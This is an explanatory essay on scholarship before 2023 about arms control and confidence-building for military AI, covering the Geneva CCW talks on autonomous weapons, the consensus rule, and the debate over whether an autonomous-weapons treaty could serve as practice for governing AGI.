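# Military AI arms control and confidence-building measures in scholarship before 2023

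## Background: military AI, arms control and who was debating them

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from tracking spare parts to proposing targets and warning of a nuclear attack. Most of the public argument about it has concerned autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but have agreed on no new binding rules. In November 2026 they settled on a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", after Russia refused the word "negotiate", as Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

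Between about 2013 and 2022, while the talks went on, scholars of law, strategy and AI policy asked more broadly whether states could restrain military AI at all, and whether their success or failure would indicate how states would handle more powerful AI later.

### What armed forces wanted AI for

Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, arranged the military uses of AI along a spectrum. It runs from tasks that civilians also give to software, such as logistics, translation, navigation and medical diagnosis, to weapons and offensive cyber operations. Decision-support systems are in the middle. They sort intelligence, predict what an adversary will do or propose targets, and leave the decision to a person. These systems were appealing because modern forces collect more sensor data than their analysts can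 look at.

In the 2010s, much of the military use of AI was still only expected. Some weapons with a degree of autonomy already existed, including automatic defences against incoming fire and armed sentry systems. The US Department of Defense had a project that used AI to interpret drone footage, and more than 4,000 Google employees protested in 2018 against their company's part in it. China's 2019 defence white paper gave AI a prominent place, and India set up a high-level defence AI council. In 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *AI and International Stability* by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. They judged that militaries were still only beginning to adopt AI and that near-term use would be limited and incremental.

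They also thought the technology was immature. Machine-learning systems learn from large sets of examples, and hardly any exist for some military tasks. There is no large data set of nuclear attacks, for instance. A system trained on too little data, or used outside the setting its designers intended, could do well in the laboratory and then fail badly in the field.

AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with many uses across the economy, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Missiles, by contrast, are discrete weapons that negotiators can define and inspectors can count, and satellites can photograph their launchers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argued that AI spreads widely because it has civilian uses, so a great many actors would have to comply with any limit on it. They also argued that a rule of "no AI" lacks the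 clarity of "no gas", because nobody agrees on exactly what counts as AI. They compared it to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, which would have left unclear whether a civilian railway could carry troops.

Scharre and Lamberth still thought some arms control was possible. States never renounced industrial technology in war, but they did ban some of its products, such as exploding bullets. On this view, limits should apply to particular military uses of AI, and the task is to find uses that states both want to restrain and can restrain. That probably helps explain why autonomous weapons drew so much of the attention, since of all the uses of AI, they look most like something states could ban.

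### Arms control by stage and by form

Arms control is agreed or tacit restraint by states in developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons, or in using weapons in certain ways. The arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat, whom Persi Paoli and colleagues quote, wrote that the term originally meant rules for limiting an arms competition, mainly the nuclear one, rather than reversing it. It later came to cover much more, including steps to reduce the risk of accidental war and to build confidence through openness. The broader sense matters for AI because several proposals that scholars made before 2023 would not have removed any weapons from service.

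Scharre and Lamberth classify arms control by the stage of a weapon's life that it restricts. States can restrict access to the underlying technology, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty aims to do. They can ban development, as in the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel landmines, or production, as in the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, though such bans usually cover both, as well as stockpiling. They can allow a weapon but limit its quantity, as the naval powers did with large warships in the Washington treaty of 1922. Or they can restrict only its use in war, as the 1925 Geneva protocol did with poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth thought restricting access was the least promising option for AI because the technology is already so widespread.

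Restraint also takes different forms. The most familiar is a legally binding treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections. Customary law develops from what states do over time, and the International Committee of the Red Cross counts the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks as part of it. Other written agreements have no legal force. Members of the Australia Group, founded in 1985, restrict exports of technology for making chemical and biological weapons, though no treaty obliges them to. States sometimes hold back without any written agreement, as when the United States and the Soviet Union both refrained from pursuing neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons, apparently by tacit understanding.

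Scharre and Lamberth reviewed the historical cases and found that whether restraint was legally binding had little or no bearing on whether it lasted. They also stress that arms control of any form is the exception. It requires some trust between rivals, which is lowest when arms control is most needed.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. It has 128 member countries, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The convention applies two general rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. One forbids indiscriminate attacks, and the other forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

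The prohibitions and limits in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are in its five protocols, while the main text is a framework that covers how states join and how they add to it. The protocols deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. A joining state has to accept at least two protocols, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*, so members can have quite different obligations. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 126 states belonged to the convention in July 2023, but only 109 belonged to the protocol on blinding lasers and 97 to the one on unexploded munitions.

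Any member may propose a new protocol on a weapon that existing protocols do not cover. In 1995 the members used this process to ban blinding lasers before anyone had used them. The laser protocol is therefore the obvious precedent for a rule on autonomous weapons. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all members, has held the formal talks on whether to make such a rule.

Both the convention and the expert group decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, define consensus as the absence of a formal objection and distinguish it from unanimity. A state that dislikes much of a text can let it pass and record its reservations, or it can object, in which case the text fails however many others support it. Critics therefore call the rule a de facto veto. Its defenders answer that security agreements are worth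 little without the states that have the weapons. Ebo and Prizeman accept both points about the CCW, where they find that consensus has helped to keep militarily significant states taking part but has made substantive progress difficult. They add that in another UN disarmament body, states can "hide behind" a lone objector whose views they share. One state's objection is therefore weak evidence that all the others were willing to accept a text.

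The consensus rule does not always favour the states that want fewer limits. In 2011 the United States and other users and stockpilers of cluster munitions tried to add a protocol on these weapons to the CCW, but it was weaker than the full ban many countries had already joined. More than 50 states declared that there was no consensus, and the draft failed, as Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) recorded.

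States that lose patience with consensus can negotiate in another forum. Human Rights Watch (2021) urged them to do so for autonomous weapons, either in a stand-alone process or under a mandate from the UN General Assembly, where they can vote. Supporters of the landmine, cluster-munition and nuclear-weapon bans had all left the consensus forums. But states that have the weapons may stay away, as every nuclear-armed state did from the negotiations on the nuclear ban.

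### Three groups and three fears

Humanitarian disarmament campaigners and lawyers were the first to raise concerns about autonomous weapons. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces the debate to 2010, when Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the General Assembly to pay attention to "lethal robotic technology". In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, recommended national moratoriums and warned that otherwise the matter would, "quite literally, be taken out of human hands".

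This group wanted to prevent unlawful killing, in which a machine strikes people protected by law and nobody is held responsible. Many of its members also held that a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity even when the target is lawful. They modelled their campaign on the one against landmines, although landmines had already maimed a great many people and the case against autonomous weapons rested on forecasts. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that the lack of public outrage may be one reason states responded with so little urgency.

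Scholars of strategic studies worried about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict starts or grows through accident or misreading. Horowitz and Scharre described several ways this could happen. If machines fight faster than people can follow, a minor accident could grow into a catastrophe before a commander could intervene, and the war could also become harder to end. In a crisis, a human patrol can act on an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas the autonomous systems of 2021 could only follow their programming. As military strength depends more on software, governments may also find it harder to judge what a rival can do. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that AI might instead make this easier by improving intelligence, which could prevent some miscalculations.

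Most of these dangers remain even if every system works properly and obeys the laws of war, so a treaty that resolved the lawyers' concerns might not address the strategists' concerns. According to Blanchard and Goussac, most states also regard the security aspects of military AI as outside the expert group's remit. Strategists therefore put much of their effort into confidence-building measures, such as notifications and shared rules of conduct, which lower the risk of unintended war, usually without removing the weapons.

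The third group was researchers who saw weapons as one part of a larger problem with advanced AI. They feared an uncontrolled race, in which each state fields systems it does not fully understand because it expects its rivals to do the same. These researchers had no formal role of their own in Geneva. Nuclear-test negotiators had drawn on a standing group of scientific experts, but Persi Paoli and colleagues found nothing equivalent in the CCW, and most interested scientists came in through advocacy organisations. The researchers therefore often appeared alongside humanitarian campaigners, though their main concern was different. The alliance has lasted. When the November 2026 conference ended, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, condemned the result alongside the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

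### The quarrel over "arms race"

Journalists began writing much more often about an "AI arms race" in about 2015. Persi Paoli and colleagues explain that, strictly, an arms race is a competition between two or more states for military superiority in the number of their weapons, their quality, or both. People used the phrase far more loosely when they applied it to AI, sometimes to mean one company's dominance, the manipulation of news feeds, or economic rivalry in general.

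Horowitz and Scharre called concern about an AI arms race overblown. Military spending on AI was still modest in 2021, despite national leaders' speeches, and adoption looked to them like a continuation of the armed forces' decades-long uptake of computers and networks. They did worry about a related danger, a "race to the bottom" on safety. A military that believes its rivals are hurrying may cut short its own testing, and its rivals may then do the same, even if total spending doesn't rise. They noted that this pressure is greatest just before and during wars, and that it may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War.

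The disagreement was partly about words. The "race to the bottom" that Horowitz and Scharre feared is very close to what the AI researchers called a race. The choice of words still mattered, because a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to skip tests. The evidence about spending and routine adoption also described 2021 and could not rule out a later race. By November 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, was describing autonomous weapons technology, including AI in targeting, as in use on the battlefield, in a statement that Løvold quotes. Such use goes well beyond "limited and incremental", but it does not by itself show that states are building against one another, as a race in the strict sense requires.

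These writers disagreed on three questions, and we can now consider each in light of several more years of events. Can we learn anything from the record of the talks on autonomous weapons about how states will govern more powerful AI? Can any form of arms control keep up with a technology that changes this fast? Can confidence-building measures still make an unintended war less likely when states will not give up a weapon?

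## The argument that autonomous weapons are a trial run for governing advanced AI

Some researchers followed the Geneva talks mainly because they hoped that agreeing on limits for autonomous weapons would give rival states practice and a precedent for governing much more capable AI. Anthony Aguirre's *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) is probably the most detailed version of this test-case argument from before 2023. Aguirre wrote it for the Future of Life Institute and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, discussion sites where many readers worry about the long-term dangers of AI. He had the impression that some of these readers doubted that autonomous weapons were important.

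The advanced AI he had in mind was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outdo people across most kinds of intellectual work. His argument has four premises, although he does not number them:

1. Autonomous weapons and AGI are hard to govern for many of the same reasons.
2. Rival states have to learn to cooperate on such problems and cannot do so at short notice.
3. Autonomous weapons are the easiest place to start, because AI researchers and the public already oppose them.
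4. An agreement on these weapons would make a later agreement on AGI more likely.

### Earlier versions

AI researchers had been campaigning against autonomous weapons for several years by then. In 2015, more than 2,500 of them signed an open letter that warned of a global arms race and predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". One critic said a ban was as unrealistic as giving up nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. Supporters replied in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons* that the letter proposed a treaty and did not ask any country to disarm alone, and that treaties had curbed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In 2017, Elon Musk and more than 100 other experts asked the UN for a ban. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in an artillery unit, answered them in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*. Three years later,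 he became one of Aguirre's main critics.

*On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from March 2020, discusses the idea that governing autonomous weapons might be practice for governing advanced AI. The host, Lucas Perry, asked how the world could handle subtler or longer-term problems with AI if it could not even agree that AI should not decide to kill. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, said this question rarely came up in Washington. He thought the reasoning was logical for anyone who already believed in the longer-term risks.

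Treaties can easily take decades, and there was some reason to think that time for practice was short. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford, reported that experts expected superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within the coming decades.

### What the two problems have in common

Aguirre listed seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. In both cases a race is natural and dangerous. Armed forces and national governments are certain to be involved with autonomous weapons, and with AGI he thought military involvement possible and government involvement likely. Secrecy is likely in both cases, and both raise hard questions about who is responsible for harm. People may be unable to predict or control either kind of system. The danger comes from incompetence in early versions and from competence in later ones.

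The most important parallel for his argument is the arms race. He wrote that arms races are easy to lose and very hard to win, because a country loses if it fails to compete and also if the competition leaves everybody in greater danger. He expected a race to the bottom on safety whether the competitors were building drones or AGI.

Aguirre also saw technical parallels. Building a weapon that kills enemies effectively is much easier than building one that can follow the laws of war, and he suspected that the second task might require AGI. A weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one, but if it can never refuse, armed forces lose a check that human soldiers sometimes provide. When autonomous weapons fight each other, each side wants its own weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit that predictability.

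A LessWrong commenter doubted that this last problem was relevant to AGI. Weapons designers have to plan for an enemy, but the commenter did not expect people working on safe AGI to face an adversarial environment unless they had already lost. That seems right for a single system that its developers are trying to make safe, but less so for the case that interested Aguirre, in which several rivals run powerful systems against each other.

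A more serious objection came from another LessWrong reader, whom Aguirre addressed as Ben. Ben saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of work on science and engineering, or on profitable services, and doubted that treaties about warfare would be a suitable tool in that case. Aguirre accepted much of this. He agreed that if AGI developed slowly, or firmly within the private sector, work on autonomous weapons would set less of a precedent and work at bodies such as the OECD would matter more. But he argued that nobody knew how AGI would develop, so it made sense to prepare for several possibilities.

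The division between civilian and military AI has since become less clear. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes weapons that use AI models developed in civilian settings, and warns that governments may therefore restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services for military advantage. So AGI built by a company could still become a matter of national security, as Aguirre supposed. But this only partly answers Ben, because a rule about when a weapon may fire does not limit how a company trains a model, even if that model is later used in the weapon.

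### Learning to cooperate, or learning to build safely

Aguirre argued that work should start early because the methods and institutions for governing AGI were unlikely to "arise quickly or from nowhere". They might grow out of the OECD, international standards bodies or the EU's rules on AI. But these tend to exclude military matters deliberately, because that makes agreement easier, so they give states no practice with the questions of national power that would dominate the worst kind of race to AGI.

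Scharre made a similar point on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He thought the specific rules for autonomous weapons might not matter much, since the stakes were "certainly not existential". He put more weight on officials, scientists, soldiers and campaigners getting to know each other and building "institutional muscle memory". His example was the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose people and working relationships came from earlier efforts to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth later wrote that small steps on military AI could lay the groundwork for future successes.

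The campaign is good evidence that experience carries over from one weapon to the next, but weaker evidence that it would carry over to an agreement on AGI, as Aguirre's argument requires. Those campaigners had learned to work outside the consensus forums, often without the major military powers. An agreement on AGI would be of little use without those powers, so it would require a different kind of practice, in working with them.

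Bogosian objected to treating a ban on autonomous weapons as practice for governing advanced AI. "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI," he wrote in reply to Aguirre, arguing that the aim should be safe and responsible development. In 2017 he had argued that the military was a great place to test the safety and reliability of AI, because machines that take human life would face the strictest requirements, and ethics panels and international watchdogs would scrutinize them. He expected that the resulting standards could then spread to many other types of AI, an opportunity states would lose if they banned the weapons.

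Aguirre replied that he could not see what states would be sacrificing. He wanted potential adversaries to practise deciding together which human decisions to hand over to machines, and then enforcing what they agreed. He also thought that a ban on every autonomous weapon was very unlikely, and that hardly anyone was calling for one. Engineers could still work on non-lethal systems and on defences.

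Bogosian was thinking of practice for engineers and procurement officers, and Aguirre of practice for governments. A partial ban could leave room for both, so Bogosian's objection is strongest against a total ban, which Aguirre did not propose. Bogosian also seems too confident in military standards. He expected strict military requirements to spread to civilian systems, but Maas, Matteucci and Cooke found, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, that many armed forces still had no clear ethics or safety standards in their procedures for buying and developing AI.

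### Whether autonomous weapons are the easy case

Aguirre relied on expert and public opinion to support his claim that this was the easiest available win. When many leading AI researchers voted on the Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI, the principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons got the most support. In an EU poll, 73% favoured a treaty to prohibit the weapons. He acknowledged that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had commissioned the polling and that another study suggested people changed their minds easily, and he assumed that the public understood little about the subject.

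The researchers may also have agreed less than they seemed to, because thousands of people can sign a letter against an arms race without agreeing on which weapons a treaty should cover. Scharre told the Future of Life Institute that some people who hear "autonomous weapon" imagine a robot vacuum cleaner with a gun on it, while others imagine the Terminator. With landmines, by contrast, everyone could see the object and what it did to people. He liked the letter's line about Kalashnikovs but thought it contained many unstated assumptions, including about why such a future would be bad.

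Aguirre's other reason was that no strong interest group was pushing for the weapons. Few arms manufacturers, if any, were making money from the sorts of weapons a treaty might prohibit, and they could earn plenty from defences against them. Bogosian rejected this. He argued that defence companies could come to support the weapons, and that national security would be a powerful force in domestic politics. He suggested that states would find it easier to agree on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. He granted that autonomous weapons might look easier to agree on at the time than other military matters, but said this would become less true the more useful they were on the battlefield.

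Events have supported Bogosian's view of the interest groups. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe arms manufacturers and defence contractors that are investing more in AI and forming partnerships with AI companies. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that a dispute involving the AI company Anthropic has given momentum to defence start-ups that want to build AI models directly into weapons. China has at times expressed support for some kind of ban, but its army has kept trying to automate almost everything it does. This does not show that Aguirre was wrong in 2020, because he called the issue tractable "at least for now", but nobody can simply reuse this part of his argument today.

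Aguirre said that an agreement on a civilian issue such as internet connectivity would prove little, because hardly anyone cares about it. He wanted to show that states could agree about something that matters to their armed forces. But the more a weapon matters to them, the harder it is to get them to give it up. Aguirre's own first candidates for prohibition were weapons with high potential for abuse and "relatively little real military advantage to major powers". This is sensible advice for getting a treaty. But it means that early success is most likely where major powers have little to lose, and they would probably expect to lose a great deal by holding back on AGI.

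### Whether a weapons treaty would help later

Aguirre thought a treaty would draw "at least some line" between what states may and may not delegate to AI, and would show that countries in a race can each do better by cooperating. The LessWrong readers mostly questioned whether anyone knew where the line should go.

Ben mainly expected that a treaty would not meaningfully improve either the military use of machine learning or the development of AGI. He thought that rules requiring a "human in the loop" were too weak, since an armed force could comply by having someone in an office press "confirm" every time without understanding what the system was doing. He compared the project to ordering social networks not to show fake news, which everyone can support as a slogan but nobody knows how to write as a rule. He thought campaigners should write a workable proposal before starting a campaign.

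Another commenter, whom Aguirre called Oliver, went further. He found it plausible that every possible law in this area would be a bad idea, because laws have to be simple and withstand people who look for loopholes. He thought the institute had not met the burden of proof for claiming otherwise.

Aguirre suggested that states prohibit certain well-defined classes of weapon, starting with small, cheap drones that hunt people. They would leave most automated defences against missiles and other unmanned objects alone, and negotiate over everything in between. For weapons that stayed legal, he proposed rules on proliferation, tracking, attribution and human control. He said that good ideas had emerged once the institute brought experts together. His proposal was still an outline, and it left the most contested weapons for later. He also argued that having no policy was not an option, because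 the US armed forces would have some policy on autonomous weapons in any case, and some of the better policies would only make sense if other countries were bound as well.

Ben also feared that a poor treaty would use up the goodwill that countries and companies had towards global rules on AI. Aguirre doubted that goodwill was in fixed supply. His intuition was that each agreement creates precedents and mechanisms that help with the next one, although he allowed that goodwill might run out, as political capital does. Ben then explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. He thought that if AI companies' first experience of regulation was a pointless and costly rule about military systems, they would expect more of the same and resist it. Oliver added that the same people were working on weapons and AGI, so a bad rule on weapons would reduce the trust they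 would need for their work on AGI.

Aguirre answered that they had chosen the wrong comparison, because a ban on autonomous weapons would resemble the bioweapons convention or the space treaty much more than domestic regulation of an industry. He considered these two treaties "almost unreservedly good". In his view, they had made the world more stable and prevented arms races, while the biotechnology and space industries stayed healthy. He thought biotechnology was arguably better off than it would have been if it had become known for making horrifying weapons.

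Oliver questioned whether the space treaty was an obvious success. He had interviewed legal experts about it and came away thinking that nobody knew quite what it meant and that none of them expected it to last. He also thought it held back industry in space by making private property on asteroids or the Moon mostly impossible. A defender of the treaty replied that it dated from 1967, before anyone had landed on the Moon, and that critics should blame later governments for failing to update it. Oliver answered that laws predictably do not get updated, so people who propose them should count this as a drawback.

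The two treaties are better evidence against the fear that arms control ruins industries than for Aguirre's premise that autonomous weapons are a trial run for governing advanced AI. To support that premise, he would have to show that one treaty made the next one easier, and neither side offered evidence about that. Aguirre said the bioweapons convention had taught the world "something" about governing dangerous technology, but he did not specify what.

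More recent writing on AGI gives another reason for doubt. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. It proposes new models, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. *The Path of Most Resistance*, also from Perry World House, compares AGI with information technologies, whose harms are hard to see and whose uses are many and ambiguous. Leaders feel less urgency about controlling such technologies than about controlling weapons, especially if control means giving up a national advantage. If these papers are right, states could not copy the text or form of a weapons treaty for AGI, but they might still benefit from the working relationships that Scharre had in mind.

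### What a failed trial would show

If success in Geneva would have been a good sign for governing AGI, failure must be a bad sign to some degree. Failure is a worse sign if success was likely to begin with, and Aguirre's own premises imply that this was a relatively easy test.

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose we start with 50% confidence that states are capable of governing dangerous AI, and that incapable states would still have had a 10% chance of agreeing on autonomous weapons. If the weapons were an easy case, capable states might have had an 80% chance of agreeing, and failure to agree should lower our confidence from 50% to about 18%. But if the forum made agreement unlikely for anyone, so that even capable states had only a 20% chance, failure should lower our confidence only to about 47%.

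The lesson for AGI depends on why states failed. If they failed because the weapons are useful and hard to define, the lesson is discouraging, since AGI would probably be more useful and no easier to define. If they failed because the forum let a single country block the rest, we learn little about talks held elsewhere. If they failed because relations between the great powers were unusually bad, the failure will be much less relevant to AGI if relations improve before it arrives.

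*Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in *Orbis*, argues that governments have been ineffectual in regulating both autonomous weapons and synthetic biology, for similar reasons: the analysis is complicated, consensus is hard to build, and institutions react to new technology when they should anticipate it. These reasons are not specific to weapons or to the talks in Geneva, so on this account the failure to regulate autonomous weapons is some evidence about how governments would handle AGI. But two technologies are a small sample, and the article also names great-power competition as an obstacle, which makes it hard to separate the causes.

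It is also too early to call the trial finished, since the states left Geneva in November 2026 with a promise to work on an instrument. In 2025, Blanchard and Goussac still described autonomous weapons as a test of whether states can collectively govern new technologies of warfare, which is narrower than the test Aguirre had in mind. Failure on that test would be stronger evidence about other military uses of AI than about systems that companies build for civilian customers.

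### The separate argument from direct risk

Aguirre also argued that autonomous weapons are dangerous enough in themselves to justify a treaty. This argument does not depend on any of the four premises, and a reader could accept or reject it regardless of whether they think the talks are useful practice for governing AGI.

Part of the argument concerns mass killing. Aguirre estimated that small armed drones might cost $100 each in mass production. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million, far less than developing a nuclear weapon. He thought the drones might fit into a single shipping container. Bogosian replied that drones that cheap had a range of only about 100 metres, that longer-range drones cost several hundred dollars or more, and that the attack would take long enough for people to get indoors. Maas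 and colleagues also concluded that drone swarms were not yet likely to cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. They judged that swarms could not compete with existing means of mass destruction at current and expected production limits and costs.

The other part concerns war between major powers, and here Aguirre offered a calculation. Imagine a war in which N soldiers would die if humans fought it. There is a probability Pn that this war, or a related one, turns into a nuclear war that kills M people. Now replace the soldiers with autonomous weapons. The N soldiers survive, but the probability of nuclear war changes to Py. The expected deaths are:

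- with human soldiers: N + Pn × M
- with autonomous weapons: Py × M

Subtracting the first line from the second gives (Py − Pn) × M − N. Autonomy therefore leads to more deaths on balance when Py − Pn is greater than N/M. If 50,000 soldiers would have died and a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people, the threshold is 0.00005, so a rise of one in 20,000 in the chance of nuclear war would cancel out the soldiers' lives saved.

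The post gives the difference as (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from its own terms. If autonomy left the risk of nuclear war unchanged, this formula would give a difference of zero, even though autonomy would have spared 50,000 soldiers. The formula would be correct only if N people died in any war that stayed conventional, whether soldiers or machines fought it. The error makes little practical difference because N is so small next to M. But under the post's formula any increase in risk would count against autonomy, while under the correct one the increase would have to exceed a threshold, and critics can reasonably ask whether the real increase would.

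Aguirre assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between 1 and 7 billion people, and cited estimates of its likelihood over the next few decades ranging from about 0.5% to 20%. He calculated that a 10% increase in this likelihood would cause between roughly 500,000 and 150 million additional expected deaths. These figures are only correct if the increase is relative, for example from 0.5% to 0.55%.

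Bogosian countered with a larger estimate of the lives saved. About 87,000 people were dying each year in conflicts involving states, and if automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. That is slightly more than the lowest of Aguirre's figures, so autonomous weapons would be expected to prevent more deaths than they cause under the most favourable assumptions, but not under middling ones. Assuming 4 billion deaths, a 10% likelihood of nuclear war and a 10% increase in that likelihood, Bogosian himself calculated an expected loss of 40 million lives. He still thought the 10% increase was too pessimistic, but he conceded that the risk of escalation to nuclear war now seemed much more important than some of the direct effects.

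The result then depends on Py − Pn, which nobody had measured. Aguirre assumed it was positive. He expected autonomous weapons to make attacks cheaper and harder to trace, and to react to each other too fast for people to intervene. A commenter on Bogosian's earlier post compared such reactions with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms helped push the US stock market down by around 10% within minutes. Bogosian thought several effects would lower Py − Pn. A government can accept compensation for a destroyed machine but not for dead soldiers, so an accidental clash between machines should be easier to settle. A surprise attack would also be riskier against an enemy who can respond instantly. If these effects outweighed the ones Aguirre expected, Py − Pn would be negative, and autonomy would save lives on both counts.

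The evidence on conventional wars has a similar gap. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that wars may become more frequent even if autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because governments would no longer fear losing their own troops. Bogosian had calculated that if half of the people who die in wars are civilians, and automation spares all the soldiers, wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before total deaths rose, which he thought highly unlikely. Neither the warning nor the calculation shows how much more often governments would go to war.

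If Py does rise, autonomous weapons may not be the main reason. Maas and colleagues saw a much higher potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons, and outlined six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. The drones that Aguirre wanted to prohibit first have little to do with most nuclear command systems, so a treaty limited to those drones could succeed and still leave much of this danger in place.

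## What the Geneva talks showed about consensus and great-power vetoes

In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to meet to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems. They have discussed the subject every year since 2014 but have never agreed to negotiate a treaty on it. By 2022, some scholars and campaigners blamed this on the consensus rule, some on the campaigners' strategy, and some on the interests of the states developing the weapons. The review conference of November 2026 was a hard test of these explanations, because this time a large majority arrived wanting a treaty and had specific proposals for getting one.

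### The talks up to 2021

The 2013 mandate covered one informal meeting of experts, in May 2014, and limited it to discussing the questions the technology raised. Two more informal meetings followed in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the members held a review conference, a larger meeting to take stock of the whole convention. According to the CCW's *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), they had agreed long before to consider holding one every five years. The 2016 conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017.

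Acheson (2017) wrote in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, a daily report on the first session, that most states wanted the group to continue with a mandate for concrete outcomes, and that the majority already saw a legally binding instrument as the best option.

The group's best-known product is a set of guiding principles. The experts agreed on ten in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, and the convention's members endorsed all eleven that November. In shortened form:

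1. International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
2. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
3. Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with the law.
4. States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command.
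5. States must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it.
6. They should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.
7. Risk assessment belongs in design, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
9. Policy should not treat the technology as if it were human.
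10. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, since it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns.

In *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States called the principles a cohesive framework and a foundation for the group's future work. Human Rights Watch (2019) had criticised the earlier list of ten, objecting that "responsibility" meant legal responsibility in one principle and something closer to human control in another. Its main complaint was that nothing in the principles pointed towards a binding instrument, although most participating states had called for one.

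The experts met three times in 2021 to look for recommendations that the next review conference could adopt. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the kinds of proposals delegations made in this period. Some wanted a binding instrument under the convention, and others a non-binding one. Some wanted only to clarify how existing law applies, or to draw up prohibitions and regulations based on it. Others thought that no further legal measures were necessary. The Sixth Review Conference, which met from 13 to 17 December 2021, did not choose among these options or open treaty negotiations. It gave the experts ten more days in 2022 to elaborate possible measures by consensus.

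### Whether the consensus rule was to blame

Campaigners most often concluded that consensus lets one state block all the others. The record up to 2021 fits that conclusion. A majority wanted a binding instrument in 2017, but four years later the members still had no mandate to negotiate one.

But more than one state objected to a binding treaty. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed a document of principles and good practices, according to the list of papers kept by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador and others called for a binding instrument the same year. If the convention had decided by vote, the second group might have won, but the treaty would probably have lacked several of the states most able to build the weapons. The consensus rule explains why the talks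 produced no treaty, but not why those states didn't want one.

### Whether campaigners copied the wrong model

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had modelled its strategy on the earlier, successful efforts against antipersonnel landmines and blinding lasers. They argued that this strategy was unlikely to produce a treaty within the CCW because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, rather than a specific object that a treaty can name, such as a landmine.

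The choice of forum made the problem worse. The landmine campaign built a large coalition of willing states and then left the CCW, which works by consensus. The ban on blinding lasers passed inside the CCW with the major military powers' acceptance. The campaign against autonomous weapons built a coalition like the landmine campaign's but stayed in the CCW, where it could not go ahead without the major powers and did not have their consent.

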